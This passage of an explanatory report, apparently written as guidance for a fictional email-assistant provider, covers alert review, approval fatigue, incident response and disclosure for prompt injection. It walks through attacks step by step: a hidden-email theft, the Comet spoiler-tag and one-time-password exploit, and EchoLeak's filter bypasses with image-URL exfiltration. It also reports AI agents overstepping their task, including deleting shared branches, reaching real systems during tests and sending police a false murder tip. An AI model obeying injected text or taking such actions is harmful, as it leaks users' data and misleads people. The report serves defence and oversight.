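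Some customers, such as law firms, may forbid all inspection. Fernhill should ask exactly what they mean. If they bar Fernhill employees from reading their mail, automated checks can still run, and staff can work with the scores and event records. If they bar Fernhill from storing the text, the harness can check each email and then discard it. The customer could also keep the full logs on its own systems, but it would then have to investigate alerts itself, and this responsibility should be written into the contract.

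If a customer also refuses automated reading for security purposes, Fernhill can still apply its fixed rules. For example, it can block outgoing mail during a summary by checking only the type of task and the name of the tool. Fernhill should give such a customer an assistant with fewer permissions, because Fernhill will be less likely to notice an attack.

The hardest conflict is over testing. Liu advises companies to test detectors on their own agents' data, which for Fernhill means other people's correspondence. Using that mail to develop a detector might make Fernhill a controller under the GDPR. When Anthropic studied flagged coding sessions in May and June 2026, it used only accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. Fernhill could likewise use only mail from customers who opt in, and add its own staff's mail and invented mailboxes. But the customers with the most sensitive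 mail are probably the least likely to opt in, so Fernhill would know least about how accurate its detector is on the mail that would do the most harm if leaked.

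## Human review of alerts and actions

Fernhill's two automated checks leave about 29 alerts a day, and a person has to decide which are attacks. At ten minutes each, the review takes about five hours. Without the second check there would be about 1,010 alerts a day, enough to occupy 21 people full time.

A person can also step in earlier, because the harness can ask the manager to approve an email before sending it. Both this approval and the work of Fernhill's reviewer are called "human review". The reviewer examines a session after it has ended, with the full log, some training and time to think. That is too late to recover a stolen message, but it may prevent the next theft. The manager could prevent the first theft, but only by noticing within a few seconds that something is wrong, based only on what is on the screen.

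### Reviewing an alert

The reviewer needs the user's request, the tool calls in order, and any suspicious item both as the sender wrote it and as the model received it. Fernhill should hide the detector's score until the reviewer has formed a first view, because a reviewer who sees 0.97 will tend to look for reasons to agree. It should also hide the assistant's explanation at first, as Anthropic does for its automated check, because people can fall for persuasive excuses too. The screen should show emails as plain text, with links and images disabled. If an AI model summarises the session for the reviewer, a hostile email may mislead that model as well.

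The reviewer then answers three questions in order.

1. Did the assistant read an instruction from outside? Ordinary requests from colleagues fit that description, so the reviewer checks who sent the text, whether it addresses the assistant and whether the sender tried to hide it. In Tuesday's theft, a stranger's email contained 94 hidden words.
2. Did the assistant follow it? The reviewer compares the instruction with the tool calls that came afterwards, and asks whether the user's request could explain them. A request for a summary does not explain a search for "password reset".
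3. What left the system? On Tuesday, eleven messages went to address A. The reviewer also checks calendar invitations, web requests and the assistant's memory, and reads the summary, because false bank details can cost the customer money even if no data leaves.

If the answer to the first question is no, the alert may still have exposed a fault. The assistant might have gone beyond the user's request without any attacker, and Fernhill would have to fix that differently.

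### Severity, escalation and disagreements

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Anthropic similarly used a model to grade flagged coding sessions for harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. A second score recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Fernhill also needs to distinguish actions the user asked for from those they didn't, because a user may have wanted to send a contract to a stranger.

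Ten levels would be too many for a small team. Five are enough if each determines who acts next:

| Level | What the reviewer found | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmless text, such as a newsletter that quotes an attack | The reviewer dismisses the alert and records why |
| 1 | A hostile instruction that the assistant ignored | The reviewer checks whether the same text reached other users |
| 2 | The assistant followed the instruction, but the harness blocked the action | An engineer investigates the same day, because only the last barrier held |
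| 3 | Data left, or the user received a false answer that could cause a loss | The reviewer calls the incident lead immediately |
| 4 | The same as level 3, but at several customers or still under way | The incident lead also calls senior management |

The reviewer should escalate as soon as data appears to have gone somewhere the user's request doesn't explain. The reruns needed to prove that a particular email caused the leak may take an afternoon, and the attacker could use a leaked password reset link in the meantime. The reviewer also logs the time, since legal deadlines may run from it. The incident lead then takes over containment.

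A second reviewer should independently judge every alert at level 2 or above and perhaps one in ten dismissed alerts. If the two reviewers disagree, the higher level applies until a third person decides. Fernhill should keep all three judgements, because frequent disagreement usually means that the reviewers' instructions are vague.

Raw agreement is a misleading measure of how consistently reviewers judge alerts, because two reviewers who each dismissed 90% of alerts at random would still agree 82% of the time. Statistics such as Fleiss' kappa correct for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people independently labeled 120 software tools by what they could do. They agreed closely on whether a tool handled sensitive data, with a kappa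 of 0.89. Deciding whether an email is an attack is probably harder.

### What each review has to produce

Fernhill should turn every review into a labelled test example that contains the item, the tool calls, the reviewer's answers and the software versions. These examples accumulate slowly. Anthropic built its test set of 52 real overreaching actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Fernhill needs permission to reuse any example that contains a customer's mail.

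A confirmed attack should also lead to a changed rule, or a note explaining why no change would help. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour and designed its automated check to block similar actions. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The check now blocks an irreversible deletion when the only permission for it is a request that vague. The equivalent rule for Tuesday's theft is the ban on searching or sending during a summary.

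Dismissed alerts also need a written reason, more specific than "false positive". A useful entry would be "Security newsletter quoting an attack; no tool calls after the assistant read it." If fifty dismissals in a month mention newsletters, an engineer can adjust the detector. If a sender later turns out to be hostile, Fernhill can find and reopen the earlier alerts. The entry would also help Fernhill explain to a regulator why it didn't consider itself aware of an attack on the day of the alert.

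### Why random samples miss rare attacks

Reviewers who read only alerts will miss attacks that didn't trigger one. They can also read a random sample of unflagged items, but finding no attacks in the sample is only weak evidence that there were no unflagged attacks.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged items and find no attacks. If 0.1% of all unflagged items were attacks, the chance of finding none would be (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the reviewers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1%, which would still allow about 1,000 attacks in a million items. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, roughly 3 divided by *n* after *n* items with no attacks.

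| Items read, no attack found | The true rate may still be as high as | Attacks per million items |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

In the example of ten attacks a day, Fernhill's checks missed about 1.4. A random sample of 3,000 items would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of including one of the missed attacks. At a minute per item, reviewers would need 50 hours to read the sample, and every item would be somebody's private mail. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they read.

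A small random sample is still worth keeping where customers allow it, because it can turn up a kind of attack that nobody thought to look for, although it can't show that attacks are rare.

### Sampling by risk and planting test attacks

Reviewers find more if they read the sessions where an attack is most likely or would do the most harm. Fernhill could select unflagged emails that came from a first-time sender, contained hidden text and preceded a tool call that the user's request doesn't explain. Suppose 2,000 emails a day fit that description and include half of the missed attacks. Reading 200 of them each day would uncover an attack about every two weeks. Reading 200 random unflagged emails a day would take almost ten years to find one.

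These numbers depend on a guess about where the attacks are, and a clean result applies only to the group that reviewers sampled. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving priority to high-risk incidents, including cases where a safeguard triggered or a person refused an action. For example, when a user refuses to send a strange email, Fernhill gets a lead without having to search for one.

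Fernhill can also plant a known number of attacks and measure the share it catches. Its testers can send hostile emails to mailboxes that imitate customers' and hold only invented data. The emails contain instructions for the assistant to send messages to an address Fernhill controls, so a successful attack harms nobody. If the detectors catch 180 of 200 attacks, their detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. By recording where each attack stopped, Fernhill can tell whether the detector, the harness or the reviewer caught it.

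The rate applies only to attacks like the planted ones. Anthropic gives the same warning about the artificial attacks that Apollo Research wrote for its coding agent. Apollo kept one set hidden so that Anthropic couldn't tune its check to those attacks. Fernhill should likewise have someone other than the detector's builders write some of the attacks. A manager outside the review team should hold the list of planted alerts, so that nobody reports one to a regulator as a real attack.

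Planted attacks also test whether reviewers are still paying attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same months.

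The agents' code may have improved, in which case the reviewers were right to approve more of it. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they didn't measure the code's quality directly. Fernhill can tell the two explanations apart because it knows the right answer for every attack it planted. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, which at Fernhill would be long runs of dismissals.

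### Which actions need approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators decide when a person must approve an action, and that they never delegate this decision to the agent. Otherwise, an assistant that had just read a hostile email would decide whether sending eleven messages to a stranger needed approval, and the email could claim that a manager had already agreed.

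An agent can still ask for approval when the rules don't require it. Anthropic trains its models to stop when they are unsure what the user wants, and on the most complex coding tasks its agent asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns. These questions are useful, but an agent may not ask them if an attacker has misled it without making it unsure.

The agencies want human approval before any high-impact action and wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. Their examples include deleting critical records and "network egress" (data leaving the system). Read literally, "network egress" covers every email an assistant sends, so Fernhill has to decide which emails are risky enough to need approval. The agencies also recommend testing whether an agent can get around the approval step. At Fernhill, a tester might check whether the assistant can put stolen text into a calendar invitation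 that needs no approval.

### How people respond to approval requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code:

| Finding | Sample and method |
|---|---|
| Users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions when new, and in over 40% by their 750th session | Usage records of people who joined after 19 September 2025; February 2026 report |
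| Users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns when new, and in about 9% when experienced | Same records |
| Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans | Usage records; August 2026 report, with no sample size |
| Testers refused 143 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 13.6% | One planted command per tester, in a test environment |

Anthropic interprets the first two findings to mean that, as users gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible for coding, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and neither reason suggests that they were catching attacks. Anthropic used its model to classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions.

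The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The planted commands are better evidence. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits approval fatigue. But fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed about five out of six planted commands even at the start.

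The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and approving a command had no consequences, so they might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing approval requests with its automated check. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could catch dangerous commands several times as often and still miss most of them.

Yan studied people more like Fernhill's users. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, calendar and travel. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned task. When the assistant asked about every action, participants approved these seven 40% of the time. This shows that people often approve things they never asked for, but it isn't a failure rate for prompt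 injection, because no attacker was involved and some of the actions looked helpful.

Some users avoid approval requests by letting agents act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had done this. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

### Asking less often and more clearly

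The simplest remedy is to ask users to approve only actions that are hard to undo. Of the 998,481 tool calls Anthropic analysed, its model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. The share would be higher for an email assistant, but Fernhill could limit requests to messages for new addresses. Fernhill's staff could not check all of these messages, but each user would see only about one request a week.

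Fernhill can also make the request easier to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoices into the report. The final request, to send the report to an approved auditor, looks normal.

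The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
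| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each one. Half of the requests were unsafe, which would have kept participants alert. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main danger when attacks are rare, as they are at Fernhill.

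An approval screen should show the user exactly what the assistant is trying to do. For example, instead of "Allow the assistant to send an email?", it could read, "You asked for a summary. The assistant is trying to send 11 messages from your archive, including a password-reset link, to an address you have never written to." The harness should write this text from its own records, because an assistant misled by a prompt injection might describe the email as a delivery confirmation.

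Another remedy is to have the user approve a plan before the work starts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual approval requests, perhaps because they read plans more carefully, but also because a plan contains more to disagree with. A plan protects against injection only if the assistant writes it before reading any outside text and the harness then enforces it, as in the CaMeL design. Anthropic adds that plans help only if they are short enough to read.

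Long tasks may also need checks along the way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming everything at the end. A check at the end of an email task would be useless if the messages had already been sent.

The best remedy is a limit that removes the need to ask users for approval. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracked where data came from and, without asking anyone for approval, blocked actions that broke the user's limits or that it couldn't assess. For one agent, it cut unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Fernhill's ban on sending messages during a summary works the same way, so Fernhill can ask for approval only when users themselves write to new addresses.

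Fernhill should set the important limits itself, because leaving users to write them works less well. In one version of Yan's study, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about.

### The illusion of oversight

The Frontier Model Forum raises a more basic objection, that approval requests which people ignore or click through may create an "illusion of oversight". The provider can point to a safeguard and the user feels in charge, but the attack still succeeds. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three permission systems, even the one that blocked the least overreach. An approval step can also shift the blame onto the manager, who clicked "allow" on a screen that Fernhill designed.

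Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents that work with few interruptions, but the evidence from its testers and from Yan's participants supports it.

The objection is much weaker where requests are few and easy to understand. A manager who sees one request a week that states the recipient and contents plainly has a fair chance of stopping a theft that every automated check has missed. Anthropic calls approval of individual actions an important backstop and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

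Fernhill can test its own approval screen by occasionally showing volunteers a clearly wrong request, with the action disabled. If they refuse only one in seven of these requests, as Anthropic's testers did, Fernhill should restrict the assistant as if nobody were checking.

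## Handling an attack and passing on what was learned

At 14:00 on Wednesday, Fernhill's analyst confirmed that the assistant had sent eleven of the purchasing manager's messages to a stranger on Tuesday morning. Nobody can unsend those messages, but the same hostile email may be in other mailboxes, one of the stolen messages contains a working password-reset link, and the harness still lets the assistant search and send mail during a summarising task.

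### Seven steps back to normal service

1. Stop the agent. At 14:10 the incident lead turns off sending for all 25,000 users. They can still send mail by hand and the assistant can still write summaries, so the disruption is modest. The switch has to be in the harness, which refuses every call to send. Telling the model to stop sending would leave the decision to the component that the attacker misled. Scheduled messages and calendar invitations also have to stop.
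2. Revoke credentials. Fernhill first copies the logs, the hostile email and the assistant's memory, because later steps could destroy evidence. It then cancels the access tokens that let the harness open the affected mailboxes. Replacing them costs each user one new sign-in. The reset link is more urgent, but it belongs to another company's service, so only the manager or the employer's IT staff can make it useless. Fernhill told the employer at 16:00, which the law would probably consider prompt. It should have telephoned about the link within minutes.
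3. Find other affected users. Fernhill searches its logs for the same email, the same destination and the same pattern of tool calls.
4. Clear poisoned memory. For one user, the assistant had saved a note to copy new supplier contracts to the attacker's address every Friday. The note would start working again as soon as sending came back. Fernhill can delete that note or restore the memory to its state before the attack, which is safer but loses harmless notes. It also has to quarantine the email itself, along with any copies in search indexes, drafts and calendar entries, or the assistant may read it again.
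5. Repair. By Friday, engineers have written version 38 of the harness, which gives a summarising task no tools for searching or sending. They also add the email to the detector's training examples.
6. Retest with variants. A tester replays the original attack and then changes it. Two variants put stolen text into a calendar invitation, which version 38 still allows, so the engineers write version 39.
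7. Restore service. On Monday, sending returns with the user's approval required for every message. Fernhill turns it on for 1% of users first and watches for blocked calls and complaints. Once the results hold up, it can limit approval to messages for new addresses.

Some attacks are clear enough for the harness to stop without waiting for an analyst. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop for models that try to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly obtain internet access. A classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Fernhill could do the same whenever a summarising task tries to send a reset link to a new address.

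### Searching for the other victims

Fernhill's simplest search uses the hostile email's fingerprint and finds identical copies in 38 mailboxes, but it would miss a copy with even one word changed. A search for the attacker's address finds reworded copies in 23 more. In 58 of these 61 mailboxes, either the user hadn't asked for a summary or the model had ignored the email's instruction. In the other three, including the manager's, messages went out.

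A third search looks for the behaviour rather than the email: a request for a summary, followed by an archive search and a message to a new address. It finds a fourth theft, which used different wording and a different destination. The victims work for three customer organisations, so the incident rises to level 4 and Fernhill must call two more customers.

A first search for incidents can easily miss some, as Anthropic found after its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan had missed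 a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. In the second, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

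The method suits Fernhill, which receives 30 million items in a month, although no prompt injection was involved. A quick search can cover all of them, and a slower one can examine what is left. Fernhill should also check that each search finds the known thefts, since a search that misses the manager's case has probably missed others. Under its retention rule, Fernhill keeps full text for only 30 days, so it would have to rely on event records for earlier months.

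### Comet and the incomplete repair

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI agent. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe attacking it with a Reddit comment. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and found the flaw while comparing Comet with their own plans.

They hid the instructions behind a spoiler tag. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It then went to a Perplexity login page, using a web address with an extra dot at the end to get around an existing authentication check, and requested a one-time password. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the password and posted it with the email address in a reply to the comment. An attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account, even though the user had only asked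 for a summary.

| Date in 2025 | What happened, by Brave's account |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first repair |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the repair incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish |
| 13 August | In Brave's final test, the flaw appears to be repaired |
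| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| Later | Brave finds that Perplexity still hasn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and reports it again |

Perplexity responded quickly, within two days, but a prompt injection flaw allows many related attacks, and a repair that stops the reported example may not stop the others. Brave's post doesn't describe what Perplexity changed, so it's unclear why the repairs were incomplete. In its later letter to NIST, Perplexity recommended backing up the model with fixed rules in code. Rewording an attack can't get past such rules, though using a new route might.

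Fernhill's tester should therefore vary more than the wording. The tester can move the instruction to an attachment or a calendar invitation, split it across two emails, or write it in another language. The tester can also change the attack's goal from sending mail to altering a summary, or send the data out through an image address. Someone who didn't write the repair should write the variants, after reading how the repair works, because a real attacker will also adapt to it.

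The tester should run each variant several times and also run ordinary mail, because a repair that stops the assistant from acting on "can you move Thursday to three o'clock?" has broken the product. Fernhill should then describe the result precisely, as "none of 60 variants worked" rather than "fixed", because the true success rate could still be as high as 5%.

### Reports from users

A poisoned summary with false bank details leaves no suspicious tool call, so the user may be the only person who can notice it. The manager can report it without knowing what prompt injection is. A button beside each summary could offer plain choices such as "Something is missing", "This is wrong" and "The assistant did something I didn't ask for".

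The button should attach the task number automatically, so Fernhill can find the log entry without asking the manager to describe what happened that morning. It should attach the text of a message only with the user's permission. If one user in a thousand presses it each day, Fernhill gets 25 reports a day, most of them about ordinary mistakes. Reports that mention payments, missing mail or unexpected messages should reach a security reviewer the same day.

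Many employers have a button for reporting phishing. A hostile email reported that way goes to the employer's security team, so that team needs Fernhill's contact details. If Fernhill uses an AI tool to sort support requests, a user who forwards the hostile email also delivers the attack to that tool, so the tool should have no access to customer accounts.

People stop reporting when they hear nothing back. A two-line reply is enough. The provider might explain, for example, that the assistant missed an email because of a formatting fault and that nobody had attacked the account.

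### Reports from outside researchers

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it once the supplier has had time to fix it. Piao and colleagues found that many AI companies do not make clear whether they welcome such reports. Fernhill should state in its policy that it accepts reports of prompt injection, give a response time, and promise not to take legal action over good-faith tests. It should also offer test accounts filled with invented mail, so that researchers can demonstrate a flaw without attacking a real customer.

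The policy also has to define a useful finding. An email that makes the assistant act against its user's wishes reveals a security flaw, even if the action does little harm in the demonstration, whereas a rude response doesn't necessarily reveal one.

These reports are harder to check than reports of ordinary software flaws because the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next. If an attack works 20% of the time, a support engineer who tries it five times has about a one in three chance of seeing it fail every time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. With 20 attempts, the chance of seeing only failures falls to about 1%. Fernhill should ask researchers how many attempts they made and how many worked, and make at least 20 attempts of its own before rejecting a report.

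### What to send the model developer

Fernhill has repaired its harness, but the model still follows the instructions in the hidden paragraph. Only the model's developer can change that, and the developer may not know about the attack. A useful report lets the developer reproduce the failure without a copy of the manager's mailbox.

| Part of the report | What Fernhill sends | What it may have to leave out |
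|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model 4.1, harness 37, detector settings | Parts of its standing instructions that are trade secrets |
| Attack text | A working copy with invented names | The original email, if it contains personal data |
| Sequence | The user's request, where the hidden text appeared, and each tool call in order | The contents of the eleven messages |
| Reliability | Succeeded in 14 of 20 runs | Nothing |
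| Consequence | The assistant sent private data to an outside address | The customer's name |
| Spread | 61 mailboxes, three customer organisations, still active on Wednesday | Which organisations |
| Plans | When Fernhill will tell customers and publish | Nothing |

Most entries in the last column come from privacy law and contracts. Fernhill handles the mail on the employer's behalf, so it can't pass the mail to another company for a new purpose just because that would be useful. Some contracts may bar Fernhill from even describing an incident without the customer's consent. Getting permission for security reports is much easier when the customer signs up than in the middle of an attack.

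Removing names can also break the attack, because models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Fernhill should test the cleaned copy before sending it. If the original works in 14 of 20 runs and the copy in 13, the copy is good enough. If the copy never works, an engineer has removed something the attack depended on and should replace it with an invented equivalent. Fernhill should send the text as a clearly labelled attachment, since the developer's staff may also use AI to read their mail.

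The developer owes Fernhill an acknowledgement, an answer on whether other customers have seen the attack, and an estimate of when anything will change. The developer may send back a retrained model, an updated detector or a recommended rule for the harness. A rule can take effect in hours, while a retrained model will probably take weeks or longer. The manager's attack and its variants should stay in the test set permanently, so that Fernhill can rerun them on each new version.

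### How OpenAI turns attacks into training

In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said at the launch that the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns (Fortune, 2025). Users were already sharing prompt injections that worked, including one that hid a "copy to clipboard" action behind buttons on a web page.

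Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a full cycle from finding attacks to repairing the product:

1. An AI model trained as an attacker writes a prompt injection.
2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including its reasoning and each action it would take.
3. The attacker uses that record to improve the injection and tries again, several times, before choosing a final version. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks, makes it better over time.
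4. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that work, with priority for those that currently defeat it.
5. Engineers use the same records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's input and other safeguards.

The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to users. OpenAI can also copy techniques it sees real attackers using and add them to the cycle.

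In one demonstration, the attacker put a hostile email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent read the email and, instead of writing the reply, sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

OpenAI reported that its attacker could direct the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. OpenAI had released a newly trained model to all Atlas users. These are good signs that the cycle finds real weaknesses. But the post does not give the attack success rate before or after the update, the number of attacks found or the time from discovery to repair, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

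OpenAI has released newer models since December 2025, so the success of a model trained then would be weak evidence about them. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI also adopted several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas. Sahib doesn't say which, but one of Brave's recommendations was to ask the user before sending any email, which OpenAI says its agents are designed to do.

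Fernhill can't copy step 4 because it has no access to the model's training, but it can copy most of the other steps. It can have a second model write variants of the manager's attack and test them overnight on a copy of the assistant, then send the successful ones to its own engineers and the model developer. This attacking model would be weaker than OpenAI's because it would have access only to the target's tool calls and whatever reasoning the developer makes available.

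### EchoLeak and the case for a public record

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's mail and documents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research group, told Microsoft about a flaw it named EchoLeak. A single email could make Copilot give an outsider data it had retrieved, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked anything.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack combined several bypasses. Its wording evaded Microsoft's prompt injection detector, and its formatting got around the filter that removed outside links. The attack then sent the stolen text out in the web address of an image that loaded automatically. Each layer of defense left a gap that the next one didn't cover.

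Microsoft completed its repair in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, and Microsoft's advisory the same day listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. CVE is a public catalogue of numbered security flaws. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that customers had nothing to install because Microsoft had repaired everything on its own servers.

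Press accounts differ slightly on the damage. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft saying that attackers had not accessed sensitive data. The second claim is stronger, and proving it would take complete logs for the whole period. A customer can judge either claim only if the supplier says which records it searched and how far back they went.

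Some suppliers would see no reason to publish a flaw they have fixed on their own servers, because customers have nothing to update. The CVE catalogue was developed to help customers identify installed software that needed an update. An entry may also attract lawsuits and give attackers ideas for other products. Microsoft nevertheless decided in 2024 to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers don't have to do anything.

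That was the right decision, mainly because a fix only prevents future attacks. Copilot's customers had been exposed for months, and those with their own records could use the entry to look for suspicious activity in that period. Other suppliers benefit too. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products, so a company that read the details could check its own products.

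Without a record, it can be impossible to tell whether a flaw was ever fixed. When Brave published two more browser flaws in October 2025, Willison (2025) noted that it was unclear from Brave's post whether the suppliers had mitigated either one.

Fernhill could publish a numbered catalogue entry whenever an outsider could have taken data or triggered a serious action while the user was working normally. The manager's case clearly meets this test. The entry should state when the exposure began and ended, what an attacker could do, what Fernhill changed, and what it found in its logs about real attacks. Smaller repairs can go into a regular summary, since the catalogue would be useless if every improvement to a detector had its own entry.

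### What to tell the people affected

A public record doesn't help the manager, who needs to know about eleven particular messages. The notice should say what happened, which data left, what Fernhill has repaired, what the reader should do and what is still unknown. For Wednesday afternoon, that might look like this:

> On Tuesday at 08:30 our assistant read an email from a stranger that contained hidden instructions. It followed them and sent 11 of your messages to an address outside your company. We list them below. Message 4 contains a password-reset link that still works. Please change that password now and sign out of all other sessions. If a supplier named in these messages writes about payment, call them on a number you already have before you pay. We have turned off sending for all users but have not yet repaired the underlying flaw. We don't know who controls the outside address,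 whether anyone has read the messages, or how many other customers the email reached. We will write again by 16:00 tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

The urgent action comes early because many people stop reading after the first paragraph or two. The notice identifies each message, since "some of your data" would leave the manager guessing whether the contracts were included. Fernhill also admits that the flaw is still there. If it had written that the problem was resolved and a variant then worked on Friday, customers would have less reason to believe the next notice.

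The employer's administrators need a second, more technical notice. It should give the sender's address, the subject line, the attacker's address and the time of each tool call, so they can search their mail server. It should also warn them not to paste the hostile email into another AI tool. The employer also has to decide whether to inform the suppliers whose messages the attacker now has, and a draft notice from Fernhill would save it time.

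Users whose assistant read the email but did not follow its instructions had no data stolen, so a line in the administrator's report is probably enough for them. A notice as alarming as the one sent to affected users would make the next real one easier to ignore.

### Early notice and the risk of helping attackers

Fernhill's notice says that the assistant obeyed hidden text but doesn't reproduce the text. Leaving it out matters because an attacker who learns the exact wording needs no programming skill to reuse it against every customer whose assistant still has the flaw.

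However, most of the information affected users need is useless to an attacker. A list of stolen messages or an instruction to change a password doesn't show how to repeat the theft. Providers worried about helping attackers therefore have reason to delay publishing the technical details, but rarely to delay telling victims.

Deciding when to warn customers who haven't been attacked is harder. A general warning lets them protect themselves by disconnecting a mailbox, but it also tells attackers where to look. If an attack is under way, at least one attacker already knows about the weakness, so Fernhill should warn everyone who can do something about it. If only a researcher knows about it, a short wait is reasonable.

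That wait differed greatly between the two published cases. Brave published 26 days after its first report to Perplexity, and a week after the flaw appeared to be fixed. This put pressure on Perplexity, but the details became public while a version of the attack still worked. EchoLeak stayed private for about five months, which gave Microsoft time to finish the fix but left customers without the information to decide whether to keep using Copilot with their most sensitive files.

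Fernhill can avoid the worst problems of both approaches by agreeing on a fixed disclosure date with the researcher and allowing one short extension. If variants still work on that date, Fernhill can publish the general method and the protective steps without the exact text of the attack. It could also switch off the vulnerable feature, which would remove most of the reason for secrecy.

### Seventy-two days to notice a false murder tip

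On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. This case and the others Anthropic disclosed with it show what happens when the company running an agent is slow to notice what the agent did. As far as Anthropic's account goes, no attacker was involved in any of them, and Anthropic didn't describe them as prompt injection.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On a police page about a murder, it wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty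 and submitted the form.

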